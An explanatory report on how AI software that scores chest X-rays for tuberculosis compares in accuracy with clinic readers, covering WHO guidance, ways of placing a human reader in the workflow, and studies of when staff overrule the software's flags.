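# Human oversight when software reads tuberculosis X-rays more accurately than clinic staff

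## How does software screen for tuberculosis, and where does a person come in?

Tuberculosis (TB) is a bacterial disease, most often of the lungs, that spreads between people through the air. Months of antibiotics cure most patients, yet TB kills more people than almost any other single infectious agent. *Global Tuberculosis Burden Declining, But Five Years Behind Schedule* (Shetty, 2026) reports the latest World Health Organization (WHO) figures, which show that TB killed about 1.13 million people in 2025 and that 88% of all cases were in 30 countries, with a quarter in India. About 10.6 million people fell ill that year, according to the Xinhua news agency report *世卫：2025年全球结核病发病和死亡人数继续下降* (Wang, 2026).

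About 10 million people developed TB in 2019, but health services diagnosed and reported only 7.1 million, according to Stop TB Partnership's *Screening and Triage for TB using Computer-Aided Detection (CAD) Technology*, a 2021 guide for TB programme managers. To find the rest, programmes X-ray large numbers of people and send those with suspicious images for a laboratory test. Computer-aided detection (CAD) is software that reads a digital chest X-ray and scores how strongly it suggests TB. In many of the clinics that use CAD, a staff member may overrule the result, and in many of those clinics the staff member reads X-rays less accurately than the software. How much harm or good that person can do depends a great deal on which step they control.

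### Why X-rays, and who reads them

The cheap way to screen for TB is to ask about cough, fever, night sweats and weight loss. But about half of the people in a community who have undiagnosed TB, confirmed by bacteria in their sputum, answer no to those questions. An X-ray can show the disease in the lungs before the person feels anything, and Scott (2025) ranks chest radiography among the most sensitive tests for active TB. However, many people with abnormal X-rays don't have TB, especially where HIV is common or where many people have had TB before (old scars can look like new disease). An abnormal X-ray therefore leads to a better test, which is used to diagnose TB.

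Radiologists are rare where TB is common. The Clinton Health Access Initiative (CHAI, 2026) puts the number as low as one per million people in some settings. In district hospitals and township clinics, reading the X-ray therefore tends to fall to whoever is on duty, who may be a general physician or a clinical officer. Clinical officers have less training than doctors and do much of the routine medical work in eastern and southern Africa. The panel behind WHO's screening guideline noted that general practitioners and others with no specific training in radiology often read chest X-rays. Below, a "reader" is any person who interprets the image, whatever their training. Readers also disagree with each other about the same image, and with themselves when they see it twice.

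Computer-aided detection (CAD) has the most obvious appeal in places like Hamisi Sub-County Hospital in western Kenya. PATH's *Diagnosing TB earlier with AI-enabled X-rays* describes how health workers there use a portable X-ray machine with built-in software that helps them pick out possible TB within minutes.

### From X-ray to treatment

*Computer-aided detection pragmatic threshold calibration in TB active case finding* (Min, 2026) describes a screening project that the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières ran in Tondo, a densely populated district of Manila. A woman of forty who feels well might come because a team is offering free X-rays in her neighbourhood.

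Staff take a digital X-ray of her chest from the front or back. The software used in Tondo is a Dutch product named CAD4TB. It passes the image through a neural network that its makers trained on many earlier X-rays, and produces an abnormality score. CAD4TB scores images from 0 to 100, while some other products use 0 to 1. Many products also colour the parts of the image that look suspicious. A score of 47 means that the image looks more like TB than one with a score of 30 and less like it than one with a score of 60. It doesn't mean a 47% chance of TB.

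Someone has to choose a threshold for the software's score, and anyone who scores at or above it goes on to the next test. The Tondo project began with a threshold of 25 and later raised it to 28 and then 32. Our imagined woman scored 47, which is above all three. If she had scored 20, she would have gone home without a laboratory test that could show whether the software had missed something.

She now coughs up sputum for the confirmatory test, which in Tondo, as in much of the world, is a rapid molecular test called Xpert. The current version detects the genetic material of the TB bacterium and gives a result within hours, according to a WHO release carried by allAfrica. It also detects mutations that signal resistance to rifampicin, one of the main TB drugs. If the result is positive, she is what WHO's *Diagnostic testing* (2025) calls a "bacteriologically confirmed" case, and she can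 start the right treatment. If it is negative, a clinician can still diagnose TB from her symptoms, history and X-ray, though most people with a negative test will go home. The sputum step may change, since in March 2026 WHO (2026) announced guidelines on tongue swabs and on tests for use close to the patient.

Between October 2022 and October 2023 the project screened 14,739 people this way and found 633 with TB, or 4.3%. A programme that tests sputum only from people who score above the threshold cannot directly count the cases below it, which is a recurring problem in judging whether a human check helps.

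Before the software was introduced, radiologists on site decided who should give sputum, and they referred about 35% of the people they saw. Afterwards, staff used the software's score to make that decision. Carnimeo's *Implementing computer‑aided detection for TB active case finding* describes interviews from the same project, in which staff said the new division of roles was difficult at first but thought the software let them screen more people and supported their clinical decisions. People still chose the threshold, collected the sputum and started treatment. The software took over reading the image, the one step where a person and the software do the same job and can give different answers.

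### Screening, triage and the arithmetic of a flag

The woman in Tondo wasn't looking for medical care. WHO uses the word "screening" only for cases like hers, in which a programme goes to a chosen group of people and tests them whether or not they have symptoms. In "triage", clinic staff decide which tests to do for someone who arrives with a cough. The same software and X-ray machine can do both, but WHO puts TB prevalence at under 5% in screening populations and 10–20% in triage. Disease also tends to be at an earlier stage in screening, so a threshold that works well in one setting may work badly in the other.

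Three measures describe how well a reader or a CAD product performs. Sensitivity is the share of people with TB who are flagged. Specificity is the share of people without TB who are not flagged. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged people who have TB. Unlike the other two, it depends heavily on how common TB is in the group. The table shows the results of one imaginary test, with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 70%, for 1,000 people in each setting.

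| Of 1,000 people X-rayed | Screening, 2% have TB | Triage, 15% have TB |
|---|---|---|
| People with TB | 20 | 150 |
| … flagged | 18 | 135 |
| … missed | 2 | 15 |
| People without TB | 980 | 850 |
| … flagged | 294 | 255 |
| … left unflagged | 686 | 595 |
| All people flagged | 312 | 390 |
| Positive predictive value | 18 ÷ 312 = 6% | 135 ÷ 390 = 35% |

In the screening column, 94% of the flags are false alarms, mostly because tuberculosis is rare among the people screened. A confirmatory test exists to separate the real cases from the false alarms. A person who checked the flags by eye and dismissed them all would be right 94% of the time, but would send home all 18 people the programme had set out to find.

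The screening project in Tondo did better than the hypothetical test. During one period it referred 32.6% of the people it screened, and 4.9% of those screened had a positive Xpert result, which is roughly 15 confirmed cases per 100 referrals. Even though TB was evidently common there, near the top of WHO's range for screening, about 85 of every 100 referrals ended without a confirmed case.

### What WHO allows

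WHO first reviewed CAD in 2016 and found too little evidence to make a recommendation. It reviewed CAD again in 2020, and in March 2021 it published its first guideline on AI software for any disease. Under WHO (2021), CAD "may be used in place of human readers" to interpret digital chest X-rays, in both screening and triage, for people aged 15 and over in populations where WHO recommends TB screening. The recommendation is conditional, meaning that WHO expects the right choice to vary with local circumstances, and WHO rated the certainty of the evidence as low.

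That evidence came from three independent evaluations of three products: CAD4TB, Lunit INSIGHT CXR and qXR. The evaluators set each product to the threshold at which it caught 90% of people with TB, then compared its specificity with that of human readers in the same studies. Panel members didn't know which brand was which. WHO could not pool the results, so the panel compared the ranges for software and people, which overlapped so much that it saw little difference between them. This evidence is weaker than the phrase "in place of" might suggest. But the panel pointed out that the readers in those studies may well have been more skilled than those in ordinary clinics. If so, the comparison made human readers look better than they usually are.

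The panel also objected that the products could not detect lung disease other than TB, whereas a person looking for TB might notice something else. That objection has since weakened, because buyers can now add other conditions to the same software, including an enlarged heart, silicosis and lung cancer, according to CHAI.

The recommendation also covers ordinary frontal images and TB of the lungs that a laboratory can confirm. It doesn't cover TB that is solely elsewhere in the body, and it may not apply to TB that a doctor diagnoses without laboratory proof. WHO (2025) lists the recommendation as "Maintained" and still conditional. *Artificial Intelligence for Tuberculosis Screening and Detection* (Nguyen, Le-Quy and colleagues, 2026), a review whose authors include a WHO staff member, also treats it as current and stresses that CAD is not a stand-alone diagnostic test.

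The list of products changed in 2025. The original three had newer versions and many competitors, so in 2024 WHO invited manufacturers to submit their software for independent testing. FIND, a non-profit in Geneva that evaluates diagnostic tests, ran the products on its own validation platform. A WHO advisory group judged the results, and in June 2025 WHO published the outcome in *Use of computer-aided detection software for tuberculosis screening* (2025), a policy statement with separate results for screening in the community and in health facilities. Six products met the standard, all for people aged 15 and over, according to EATG's *WHO approves six software products for the computer-aided detection of TB* (2025). They include CAD4TB and Genki, which DeepTek makes in India. WHO still does not recommend CAD for children under 15, whose TB often looks different on an X-ray, and it reminded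 programmes to confirm a positive screen before starting treatment.

By then the software was already in wide use. The Global Fund, which finances programmes against AIDS, TB and malaria internationally, spent more than US$193 million on AI-enabled TB screening in over 20 countries between 2021 and 2025, according to its *How AI Is Accelerating the Fight Against an Ancient Killer* (2025). In March 2026 its director, Peter Sands, put the number of countries at more than 22, according to Ya Libnan's *AI is helping find the people the world’s deadliest infectious disease leaves* (2026). These figures don't show how many X-rays the software reads, and they leave out programmes that other donors or governments pay for. Growth is not assured, because many of the licences that programmes bought in those years are now running out. In July 2026 CHAI negotiated a lower price of $2,500 to $2,850 a year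 per X-ray machine, partly because domestic budgets could not cover renewals at $7,000 to $12,000.

### Four places to put a reader

The wording "may be used in place of human readers" allows a programme to remove the reader but doesn't require it. WHO's *Determining the local calibration of computer-assisted detection (CAD) thresholds and other parameters*, April 2021 guidance for programmes that have decided to use CAD, describes four ways to arrange the work, which give the reader very different powers. The words "a human checks the software" could describe three of them. Here, an override is any final human decision that departs from the CAD result, and a veto is an override that stops a flagged person from getting the confirmatory test. The numbers below are again from the screening column of the table.

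**CAD first, then a reader.** The software reads all 1,000 images and passes the 312 it flags as abnormal to a person, who makes the final interpretation before anyone gives sputum. The reader can cancel a referral but can't add one, because they never see the other 688 images, which include those of the two people with TB whom the software missed. At best, the reader keeps all 18 correct flags. If they wrongly dismiss three of those 18 and rightly dismiss half of the 294 false alarms, the programme saves 150 Xpert tests but sends three more people home with untreated TB. Whether that is worthwhile depends on the price and supply of tests and the reader's skill, but every wrongly dismissed case of TB lowers sensitivity.

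**CAD with a sample of results checked.** Everyone above the threshold goes for the confirmatory test, and a person rereads some of the images. In WHO's example, they reread all of the images the software classed as abnormal and 10% of those it classed as normal. The reader can't cancel a referral. They could add one if they spotted TB in one of the 69 or so normal images in the sample, provided that the programme acts on what they find (WHO's description leaves this open). This is an unreliable safeguard for individual patients, because the chance that the sample contains at least one of the two missed cases is about one in five. It makes more sense as a check on the software, since a run of disagreements could alert the programme to a bad threshold or a faulty X-ray machine.

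When CAD replaces the human reader, every abnormal result leads straight to a confirmatory test. No one rereads the images, so no one can cancel or add a referral based on the X-ray. A clinician who is worried about a patient's cough can still order a sputum test, as they could without an X-ray. Most of the human judgement about images goes into choosing the threshold for an abnormal result, before the patient arrives.

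**CAD and a reader in parallel.** The software and a human reader both read every image, and the programme refers anyone whom either one flags. The reader therefore can't remove anyone whom the software has flagged. Compared with the software alone, this can only raise sensitivity and lower specificity. If the reader flagged one in ten of the 688 images that the software had passed, the programme would pay for about 69 more tests and find at most two more people with TB. It also wouldn't save any reading time, since a person still looks at all 1,000 images.

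When a weak reader can veto the software, their mistakes lead to missed diagnoses, and nothing corrects these unless the person comes back sicker. When the reader works in parallel with the software, their mistakes mostly lead to unnecessary Xpert tests, and a negative result corrects most of them within a day or so.

WHO lists the four arrangements as possible uses without ranking them. Stop TB Partnership rejects replacing health workers as a goal and suggests using CAD to ease radiologists' workload, for example by putting urgent images first. It also wants a physician to review all the clinical evidence before any diagnosis. But that physician comes in after the laboratory test, with much more evidence than an X-ray, and cannot help a patient whom a reader has already sent home.

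## Is the software really more accurate than the people who check it?

The number of TB cases that software and clinic staff each catch doesn't show which reads X-rays more accurately, because it also depends on how many people each one flags. Software that flags half of a queue will usually catch more TB than a careful doctor who flags one person in a hundred, but so would flagging everyone, which takes no skill. Several widely quoted comparisons have this problem, including the largest one from ordinary clinics.

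### Stricter, or worse?

A reader who flags few people may read X-rays well but want strong evidence before sending anyone for a test. A supervisor can correct this by asking for more referrals. Another reader may have trouble telling TB from other shadows on the lung. If this reader flags more people, they will find more TB, but with more false alarms per case found than the software would have raised.

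The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve separates the two. Its vertical axis is sensitivity, and its horizontal axis is the share of people without TB who get flagged, which is 100% minus specificity. When the threshold is above every score, the software flags nobody, and its point on the graph is in the bottom left corner. As the threshold comes down, each newly flagged person with TB moves the point up, and each newly flagged person without TB moves it to the right. At the lowest threshold, the software flags everyone and the point reaches the top right corner. The curve for good software climbs steeply and then levels off, while the curve for software that scored images at random would follow the diagonal.

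Researchers often summarize the curve by the area under it, called the AUC. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen person with TB gets a higher score than a randomly chosen person without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, and 1 is perfect.

A reader who answers only yes or no has no adjustable threshold, so they appear on the same graph as a single point. If the point lies on CAD's curve, the reader performs as CAD would at some threshold. If it lies below the curve, CAD finds more of the TB when its threshold is set to match the reader's specificity, so the choice of threshold can't explain the gap. From here on, a reader counts as less accurate than CAD only in this second case.

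EMJ's *CAD Chest X-Ray for Tuberculosis Diagnosis* describes a comparison in which one CAD product and two radiologists read X-rays from 498 patients with symptoms. Measured against Xpert, the software had a sensitivity of 76.5% and a specificity of 85.9%. Radiologist B had the same sensitivity but a specificity of only 82.3%, and was therefore less accurate. Radiologist A missed more TB but raised fewer false alarms, with a sensitivity of 64.7% and a specificity of 91.9%. Ranking A against the software would require knowing the software's sensitivity at that same specificity. The percentages and totals imply that only about 17 of the 498 patients had confirmed TB, so A missed only two more people than the software did.

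### Readers in studies

WHO's panel compared wide ranges of accuracy before it recommended CAD. For screening, WHO reported that the software had a sensitivity of 90–92% and a specificity of 23–66%, while human readers had a sensitivity of 82–93% and a specificity of 14–63%. For triage, the software had a specificity of 25–79% at about 90% sensitivity, while human readers had a sensitivity of 89–96% and a specificity of 36–63%. Most of the variation comes from differences between populations and products. Only a comparison within each study could show whether a given reader was less accurate than the software.

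Two evaluations from 2021 made that kind of comparison with newer software. One, in Bangladesh, covered 23,954 people and five products. All five significantly outperformed experienced readers, according to the summary in *The performance of computer-aided detection for chest radiography in tuberculosis screening* (Xin, Wang and colleagues, 2025).

The other study came from Vietnam and tested more products on fewer people. Codlin, Dao and colleagues (2021), in *Independent evaluation of 12 artificial intelligence solutions for the detection of tuberculosis*, used 1,032 X-rays from mobile screening in Ho Chi Minh City, including 133 from people with a positive Xpert result. Two TB doctors reread all the images without knowing the results. The "Expert Reader" had over 30 years' experience at a specialist lung hospital and the "Intermediate Reader" had five. For each product, the team found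 the threshold that matched each doctor's sensitivity and then compared specificity.

None of the 12 products significantly beat the expert, who found 127 of the 133 cases, and six did significantly worse. The intermediate reader found 109 cases and raised 386 false alarms. When set to find the same number of cases, qXR raised 307 false alarms, CAD4TB 309 and Lunit 314, and all three were significantly better than this reader. But five other products, including one with an AUC of 0.50 (no better than chance), were significantly worse than the same reader, so whether a checker is less accurate than the software depends on which product the clinic bought.

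The way Codlin and colleagues chose their images both helps and hurts the two doctors in the comparison. Most of the people in the collection had given sputum because a radiologist in the field had called their X-ray abnormal. The collection therefore includes few of the cases that radiologists tend to overlook, which helps the doctors, but many healthy people whose X-rays radiologists tend to misread as abnormal, which hurts them. Codlin and colleagues ran only three of the products themselves (qXR, CAD4TB and Genki). The companies behind the other nine, including Lunit, processed the images themselves and sent back scores.

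More recent evidence comes from South Africa. Scott, Perumal and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical evaluation of computer-aided digital x-ray detection of pulmonary tuberculosis*, pooled five community screening studies and compared 501 people who had TB with 938 who didn't. They counted someone as having TB if either Xpert Ultra or a sputum culture was positive. Expert readers had recorded whether each X-ray showed any abnormality and whether it showed features of active TB. These readings give two points on the graph, one for a loose reading and one for a strict one. Scott and colleagues tested version 7 of CAD4TB, which was also one of the 12 products in Codlin's study, so one table can show both studies' results.

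| Reader | Reader's sensitivity | Reader's specificity | CAD4TB's sensitivity | CAD4TB's specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vietnam, expert | 95.5% | 42.2% | 95.5% | 45.3% |
| Vietnam, intermediate | 82.0% | 57.1% | 82.0% | 65.6% |
| South Africa, experts, any abnormality | 85.6% | 49.8% | 85.4% | 54.1% |
| South Africa, experts, features of active TB | 70.7% | 63.5% | 79.0% | 65.9% |

In the last row, the software found more of the 501 cases than the experts did (396 against 354) and raised fewer false alarms (320 against 342). When the experts flagged any abnormality, the two found almost the same number of cases, and the software's lead narrowed to 40 fewer false alarms among 938 people. But at the threshold its maker recommends, CAD4TB found only 62.1% of the cases, fewer than the experts found on either reading. A comparison at that threshold alone would have hidden the fact that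 the software was the better reader.

The published averages for a different product, tested in Zambia, do not settle whether it is more accurate than radiologists. Kazemzadeh and colleagues tested the TB-reading system on 1,827 adults who had symptoms, a household contact with TB or newly diagnosed HIV, and used sputum culture to establish who had the disease. According to a 2025 summary by 2 Minute Medicine, the system had a sensitivity of 87% and a specificity of 70%, while ten radiologists in India averaged 76% sensitivity and 82% specificity. The system caught more TB but raised more false alarms. It met the study's standard for non-inferiority, meaning it was no worse than the radiologists by more than a margin fixed in advance.

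These results don't show whether the system was more accurate than the radiologists. An ROC curve of the usual shape that passes through the system's result could have a sensitivity anywhere from 52% to 85% at the radiologists' specificity, and the radiologists' sensitivity of 76% is well inside that range. Averaging also makes the radiologists look slightly less accurate than they were. If ten readers of differing strictness were all on the same ROC curve, their average would fall below it.

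*A multi-country head-to-head accuracy comparison* (Worodria, Castro and colleagues, 2026), the newest large comparison, tested seven products but no human readers. The X-rays came from 3,901 adults in India, Madagascar, the Philippines, South Africa, Tanzania, Uganda and Vietnam who had come to outpatient clinics after coughing for at least two weeks. With each product set to catch 90% of the TB, specificity ranged from 30.9% to 73.5%. CAD4TB had the highest, and qXR and Lunit's INSIGHT CXR also passed 70%, the minimum in WHO's 2014 targets, which WHO (2025) has since updated. Among the 850 people without TB in the earlier triage example, the best product would raise about 225 false alarms and the worst about 587. A clinical officer of average skill could easily be less accurate than one of these products and more accurate than another.

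### Readers at work

Study readers are mostly better than the staff who check CAD in a district clinic, as WHO's panel suspected. Researchers recruit specialists because they want a demanding benchmark. Codlin and colleagues thought their intermediate reader resembled the radiologists who work on mobile screening days, but this doctor worked at a specialist respiratory hospital and was probably more experienced than a generalist in a quiet clinic. Reading conditions also differ between studies and screening programmes. On a screening day in Ho Chi Minh City, one radiologist reads about 300 images as they arrive, and fatigue is a worry. The radiologists in the Zambian comparison knew that the images came from a place with a lot of TB and had instructions to read for sensitivity.

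Study readers are at a disadvantage because they usually see only the image, while someone in a clinic may also know that the patient is thin and has been coughing for a month. Still, if good CAD matches a doctor with 30 years of experience reading lung X-rays and beats one with five, it very likely beats a clinical officer with little training in radiology. This is an inference, because none of the studies above compared CAD with clinical officers.

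*AI-Powered Chest X-Ray for Diagnosing Pulmonary Tuberculosis* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compares CAD's readings of X-rays with the reports radiologists wrote at the time in Yichang, a city in central China. The X-rays were taken between 2022 and 2024 at 7 county hospitals and 32 township health centres, from 93,319 patients over 15 who had come with symptoms. Jiang and colleagues counted a radiologist as having flagged a patient if the report's conclusion named TB. They then ran the images through a Chinese product, JF CXR-1 version 2, at its maker's threshold of 0.35. Nobody treating the patients had seen these scores. They also searched China's national TB register for patients whose disease a laboratory had confirmed within six months after the X-ray, and found 273.

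The software flagged 13,515 people (14.5%), including 229 of the 273 with confirmed TB. The radiologists flagged 679 people (0.7%), including 70 with confirmed TB, all of whom the software had also flagged. Both missed 44 people with confirmed TB. Of the people the software flagged, 1.7% had confirmed TB, compared with 10.3% of those the radiologists flagged.

The software caught 84% of cases and the existing system of diagnosis caught 26%, but the software flagged 20 times as many people to do so. Jiang and colleagues call the comparison asymmetric and present it as evidence that the existing system finds too few cases, not as a contest.

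Their breakdown by score makes it possible to adjust for part of the difference. At a threshold of 0.75, the software would have flagged 4,618 people, or 4.9% of patients. Of those, 189 (4.1%) had confirmed TB, which was 69% of all the cases. The software would still have flagged nearly seven times as many people as the radiologists did. A fair comparison would count the TB cases among the 679 people with the highest scores. If there were more than 70, the radiologists would be less accurate in the strong sense.

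Jiang and colleagues don't give that count, but their figures show it can't exceed 189, the number of cases among everyone who scored above 0.75. At the other extreme, the top 679 would contain about 28 cases if cases were spread evenly through that group, with a score of 0.99 no more worrying than one of 0.76.

The same bounds are much tighter for one year of the three-year study by Xin and colleagues. The study took place in Jiangshan, in eastern China, where a screening project X-rayed rural residents aged 65 and over every year from 2020 to 2022. The readers were more skilled than those in most clinics. Two experienced radiologists from county hospitals read each image, and a more senior one settled disagreements. Xin and colleagues later ran the same version of JF CXR-1 at the same threshold and checked the results against the same national register.

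Across 129,776 readings, the software flagged 12.4% and caught 84 of 101 confirmed cases. The radiologists flagged 1.2% and caught 46, all but one of which the software had also flagged. The table sets both Chinese studies side by side. Its last column gives the lowest and highest number of cases that the software could have caught by flagging only as many people as the radiologists did. (For Jiangshan, the size of the top-scoring group is approximate, because Xin and colleagues divided the flagged people into quarters.)

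| | Flagged by radiologists | Cases among them | Scored above about 0.75 | Cases among them | Cases CAD could catch with as few flags as the radiologists |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yichang, 2022–2024 | 679 | 70 | 4,618 | 189 | 28 to 189 |
| Jiangshan, 2020 | 367 | 13 | about 1,530 | 18 | 4 to 18 |
| Jiangshan, 2021 | 335 | 11 | about 1,260 | 21 | 6 to 21 |
| Jiangshan, 2022 | 877 | 22 | about 1,245 | 24 | 17 to 24 |

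In every row, the radiologists' count falls inside the range, so neither study shows that they were less accurate in the strong sense, though they were far stricter. In 2022, when the software's and the Jiangshan radiologists' numbers of flags were closest, the software could have found at most two more of the cases that reached the register than the radiologists did.

Human readers can also find more cases by accepting more false alarms, as those radiologists seem to have done. In 2022 they flagged 2.2% of participants, up from 0.8% the year before, and the share of confirmed cases they caught rose from 32% to 55%. The share of flagged participants who turned out to have TB fell only from 3.3% to 2.5%. The radiologists may have seen sicker patients that year, but the simplest explanation is that they had begun to flag X-rays more readily.

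Rough parity would also fit what Codlin and colleagues found for this product. They tested version 3 of JF CXR-1. At the same sensitivity as the intermediate reader, a doctor, its specificity was 57.8%, against the doctor's 57.1%. Versions can differ, so this is only a hint about version 2. qXR, CAD4TB and Lunit all did clearly better on the same images.

The overlap between the software's cases and the radiologists' also depends on the threshold. At 0.35, the radiologists found almost no confirmed cases that the software had missed. In Yichang they flagged 41 people whom the software had passed, and none had confirmed TB. In Jiangshan they flagged 148 such people over three years, and one had confirmed TB. If a programme raised the threshold until the software flagged 1% of patients, radiologists would probably catch some cases the software missed.

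### Who counts as having TB?

The bounds in the table assume that the register correctly records who had TB, but it probably favours the radiologists. In Jiangshan, the project sent people to a TB hospital for laboratory tests if the radiologists had found signs of active disease. The software scores didn't exist yet, so the project couldn't use them to decide whom to send. A person with TB whom only the software would have flagged entered the register only if they were tested for some other reason. This is verification bias, the distortion that arises when a screening result decides who gets the confirmatory test. The same thing presumably happened in Yichang, where a report that named TB gave the doctor a reason to order a confirmatory test.

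Some of the software's apparent false alarms were probably TB. In Jiangshan, 27 of the 34 people whose TB was confirmed in 2021 had scored above the threshold in 2020, when the software flagged only 12% of participants. Xin and colleagues suggest that the software may have picked up early disease that the radiologists couldn't yet see, or that it may have flagged old scars in people whose TB later came back.

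*Diagnostic Accuracy of Chest X-ray Computer-Aided Detection Software* followed 483 people in South Africa who lived with someone who had drug-resistant TB. The study's routine check, a single sputum sample, found 7 people who already had TB. Two or three further samples from each person, which staff helped them to produce, brought the total to 23. Over a median of 4.6 years, another 38 people developed the disease. Among people who scored above the recommended CAD thresholds but had a negative routine sample, more than 30% were later found to have TB, either from the extra samples or during follow-up. These people were at unusually high risk, so the figure doesn't apply to a clinic in Yichang, where about 13,300 of the software's flags had no confirmed case. But if even 1% of those flags were undiagnosed TB, they would add 133 cases to the 273 in the register, enough to change the result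 there.

The comparison is also biased in the other direction, against the Yichang radiologists. A report that concluded "pneumonia" and advised more tests counted as a miss, even if it led straight to the right diagnosis. All 203 patients whose reports didn't name TB still had a confirmed diagnosis within six months. In Jiangshan, the radiologists had seen a lung abnormality in 30 of the 55 cases they missed, but recorded it as something other than TB.

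The best check is to test everyone's sputum, whatever their X-ray looks like, and to use culture, in which a laboratory tries to grow the bacteria over several weeks. Even culture misses some disease. Of the 501 people with TB in the study by Scott and colleagues, 96 were positive only on culture and 158 only on Xpert Ultra. Xpert by itself can do badly in screening, where people tend to have fewer bacteria in their sputum. Codlin and colleagues cite programmes in which it found as few as 57% of the cases that culture found. They argue that the missed cases lower the measured accuracy of doctors and software equally, but this is true only if both would have flagged those cases equally often.

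Some evaluations treat an expert panel's judgement as the truth instead. *Performance of Computer‐Aided Detection Software in Tuberculosis Case Finding* (Cao, Feng and colleagues, 2025) describes a first test of JF CXR-1 version 3 on expert-annotated images, before its use in the township clinics of Zhongmu County. *Diagnostic accuracy of three computer-aided detection systems for detecting pulmonary tuberculosis* (Gelaw, Kik and colleagues, 2023) compares products with both a laboratory and a radiological standard, using X-rays of people applying to migrate.

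A panel is cheap and gives an answer for every image, but scoring against it measures agreement with radiologists. If the panel mistakes an old scar for active disease, a reader who makes the same mistake is marked correct. If the software spots real TB that the panel missed, that counts as a false alarm. Software can therefore never score higher than the panel, however good it is, and a reader with similar training to the panel has an advantage. A panel is better suited to judging whether an image looks abnormal at all. Kazemzadeh and colleagues used three radiologists to judge a second system, built to find any abnormality, and it reached a sensitivity of 97% and a specificity of 79%. Scoring higher than the TB system, which reached 87% and 70%, doesn't mean that it was better at finding TB.

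### Patients whom the software reads badly

An average over all adults can hide large differences between groups. In the South African data, CAD4TB had an AUC of 0.85 among people without HIV and 0.76 among people with it. The AUC was also 0.85 among people aged 55 or under and 0.76 among older people. It was 0.77 among people who had had TB before and 0.84 among everyone else. Scott and colleagues point out that people with HIV and older people are more likely to die of TB, so missing the disease in these groups is more dangerous.

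Past TB reduces the software's accuracy most consistently. Six of the seven best products in Codlin's evaluation did significantly worse on people who had had the disease. The AUC of qXR fell from 0.86 to 0.73, and that of JF CXR-1 from 0.82 to 0.66. Old scars raise the scores of people who are now well. The reference standard may add to the problem, because Xpert can stay positive for many months after successful treatment.

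In Codlin's data, CAD4TB and JF CXR-1 did significantly worse on people aged 55 and over, while qXR and Lunit did not. In Yichang, the software's flags were much less likely to be right in patients aged 80 or over. The findings conflict on people without symptoms, who are the main reason for screening with X-rays. Scott and colleagues found CAD4TB less accurate for them (an AUC of 0.79, against 0.85 for people with symptoms), but Codlin and colleagues found no significant difference for any of the seven best products.

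A programme can deal with some of this by setting a different threshold for each group. In the seven-country comparison, tailored thresholds evened out much of the variation between countries and groups, but not for people with HIV, people aged 50 and over, or people who had had TB. Changing the threshold only trades missed cases against false positives, and in these patients the software is worse at telling who has TB, whatever the threshold.

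If the software is less accurate for some patients, that is a reason to prefer a human reader only if the human's accuracy drops by less. Old scars and the faint or unusual signs of TB in people with HIV are hard for human readers too. Codlin and colleagues suggest an experienced reader, or a separate threshold, for people with past TB, but their breakdown by patient group covers only the software. In Jiangshan, the software missed 17 cases, 8 of which it had classed as old TB. The experienced radiologists caught only one of the 17.

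None of the larger studies above included children under 15, so we can't use them to compare the software with clinic staff for this age group. WHO's recommendation also leaves these children out. In a clinic that treats whole families, a staff member who reads a mother's X-ray less accurately than the software may therefore be the only reader for her child's X-ray.

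## How often do staff overrule the software, and are they right?

There are few published figures on what clinic staff do when they disagree with the software. Staff rejected 73% of its flags in a study of township health centres in China and 58% in a study of district health facilities in Vietnam. Most of those decisions were probably right, since most flags are false alarms. But the staff in China also rejected at least 15 of the 70 images of active TB that the software had flagged. Nobody knows how many TB cases the staff in Vietnam rejected, because the people whose flags they rejected didn't get a sputum test.

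### Thirteen township health centres

From June to December 2020, Cao and colleagues tested the software JF CXR-1 version 3 in 13 township health centres in Zhongmu County, in central China. The 3,705 patients were aged 15 and over and had come for a chest X-ray for any reason; only 28% had a cough. A local radiologist recorded a diagnosis for each image. The software then scored the image, using a threshold of 0.5, and the radiologist recorded a final diagnosis after seeing the result. Comparing the two diagnoses shows how often the radiologists changed their minds after seeing the software's result.

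There wasn't enough money to test everyone's sputum, so the reference standard came from a panel of one radiologist and two clinicians, each with more than ten years' experience. An image counted as active TB only if all three agreed, and 76 images met that criterion. On their first reading, the local radiologists found 25 of the 76 (33%) and raised 26 false alarms. The software found 70 (92%) and raised 198 false alarms. As in Yichang, the radiologists were far stricter than the software about which images they flagged, which explains at least part of the gap in sensitivity.

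The software flagged 226 images that the radiologists had not. After seeing its results, the radiologists accepted 30 of these flags (13%) and rejected 196. They had also flagged 9 images that the software had not, and they withdrew 5 of those flags. They seem to have been more willing to drop their own flags than to accept the software's, though 9 images are too few to be sure.

Cao and colleagues don't say how many of the 226 images that only the software flagged showed active TB, but their published totals imply that between 45 and 51 did. The software found 70 of the panel's 76 cases. The radiologists found 25, all among the 51 images they flagged at first. If the software also found all 25, it alone found the other 45. But the radiologists' 51 images included 9 that the software passed, and those 9 could include some or all of the 6 cases it missed. If they included all 6, only 19 cases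 were found by both, and the software alone found 51.

| Who flagged the image at first | Images | Active TB, by the panel's reading |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologist and software | 42 | 19 to 25 |
| Software only | 226 | 45 to 51 |
| Radiologist only | 9 | 0 to 6 |
| Neither | 3,428 | 0 to 6 |

The same totals limit how much the radiologists could have gained from seeing the software's results. At best, all 30 of the software's flags they accepted were TB and none of the 5 flags of their own that they dropped was. They would then have found 25 + 30 = 55 of the 76 cases, a sensitivity of 72%. At worst, all 30 were false alarms and all 5 were TB, which leaves 20 cases, or 26%. If they had accepted flags at random, their sensitivity would have been about 40%. Even the best case is well below the 92% the software reached alone.

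Of the 196 flags the radiologists rejected, between 15 and 51 were TB cases, so 74% to 92% of the rejections were correct. A perfect reader would also have rejected most of the 226 flags, accepting 20–23% of them. A low acceptance rate is therefore not a sign of bad judgement by itself, and which flags the radiologists accepted matters more.

The radiologists' caution did spare people a trip to the county TB service. The final readings flagged 76 people (coincidentally also the number of TB cases), whereas the software alone would have flagged 268. Compared with the software alone, the radiologists avoided 3 to 12 false alarms for each additional TB case they missed.

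It isn't clear that anyone in Zhongmu went without a test as a result. Cao and colleagues write that suspected patients identified by the radiologists and the software went on to the county's centre for disease control, so a flag from either may have been enough. They recorded the final diagnosis to find out whether radiologists would accept the software's results, and report no laboratory findings. The panel's rule may also make the rejections look more accurate than they were, since a flag that two of the three experts agreed with still counted as a false alarm.

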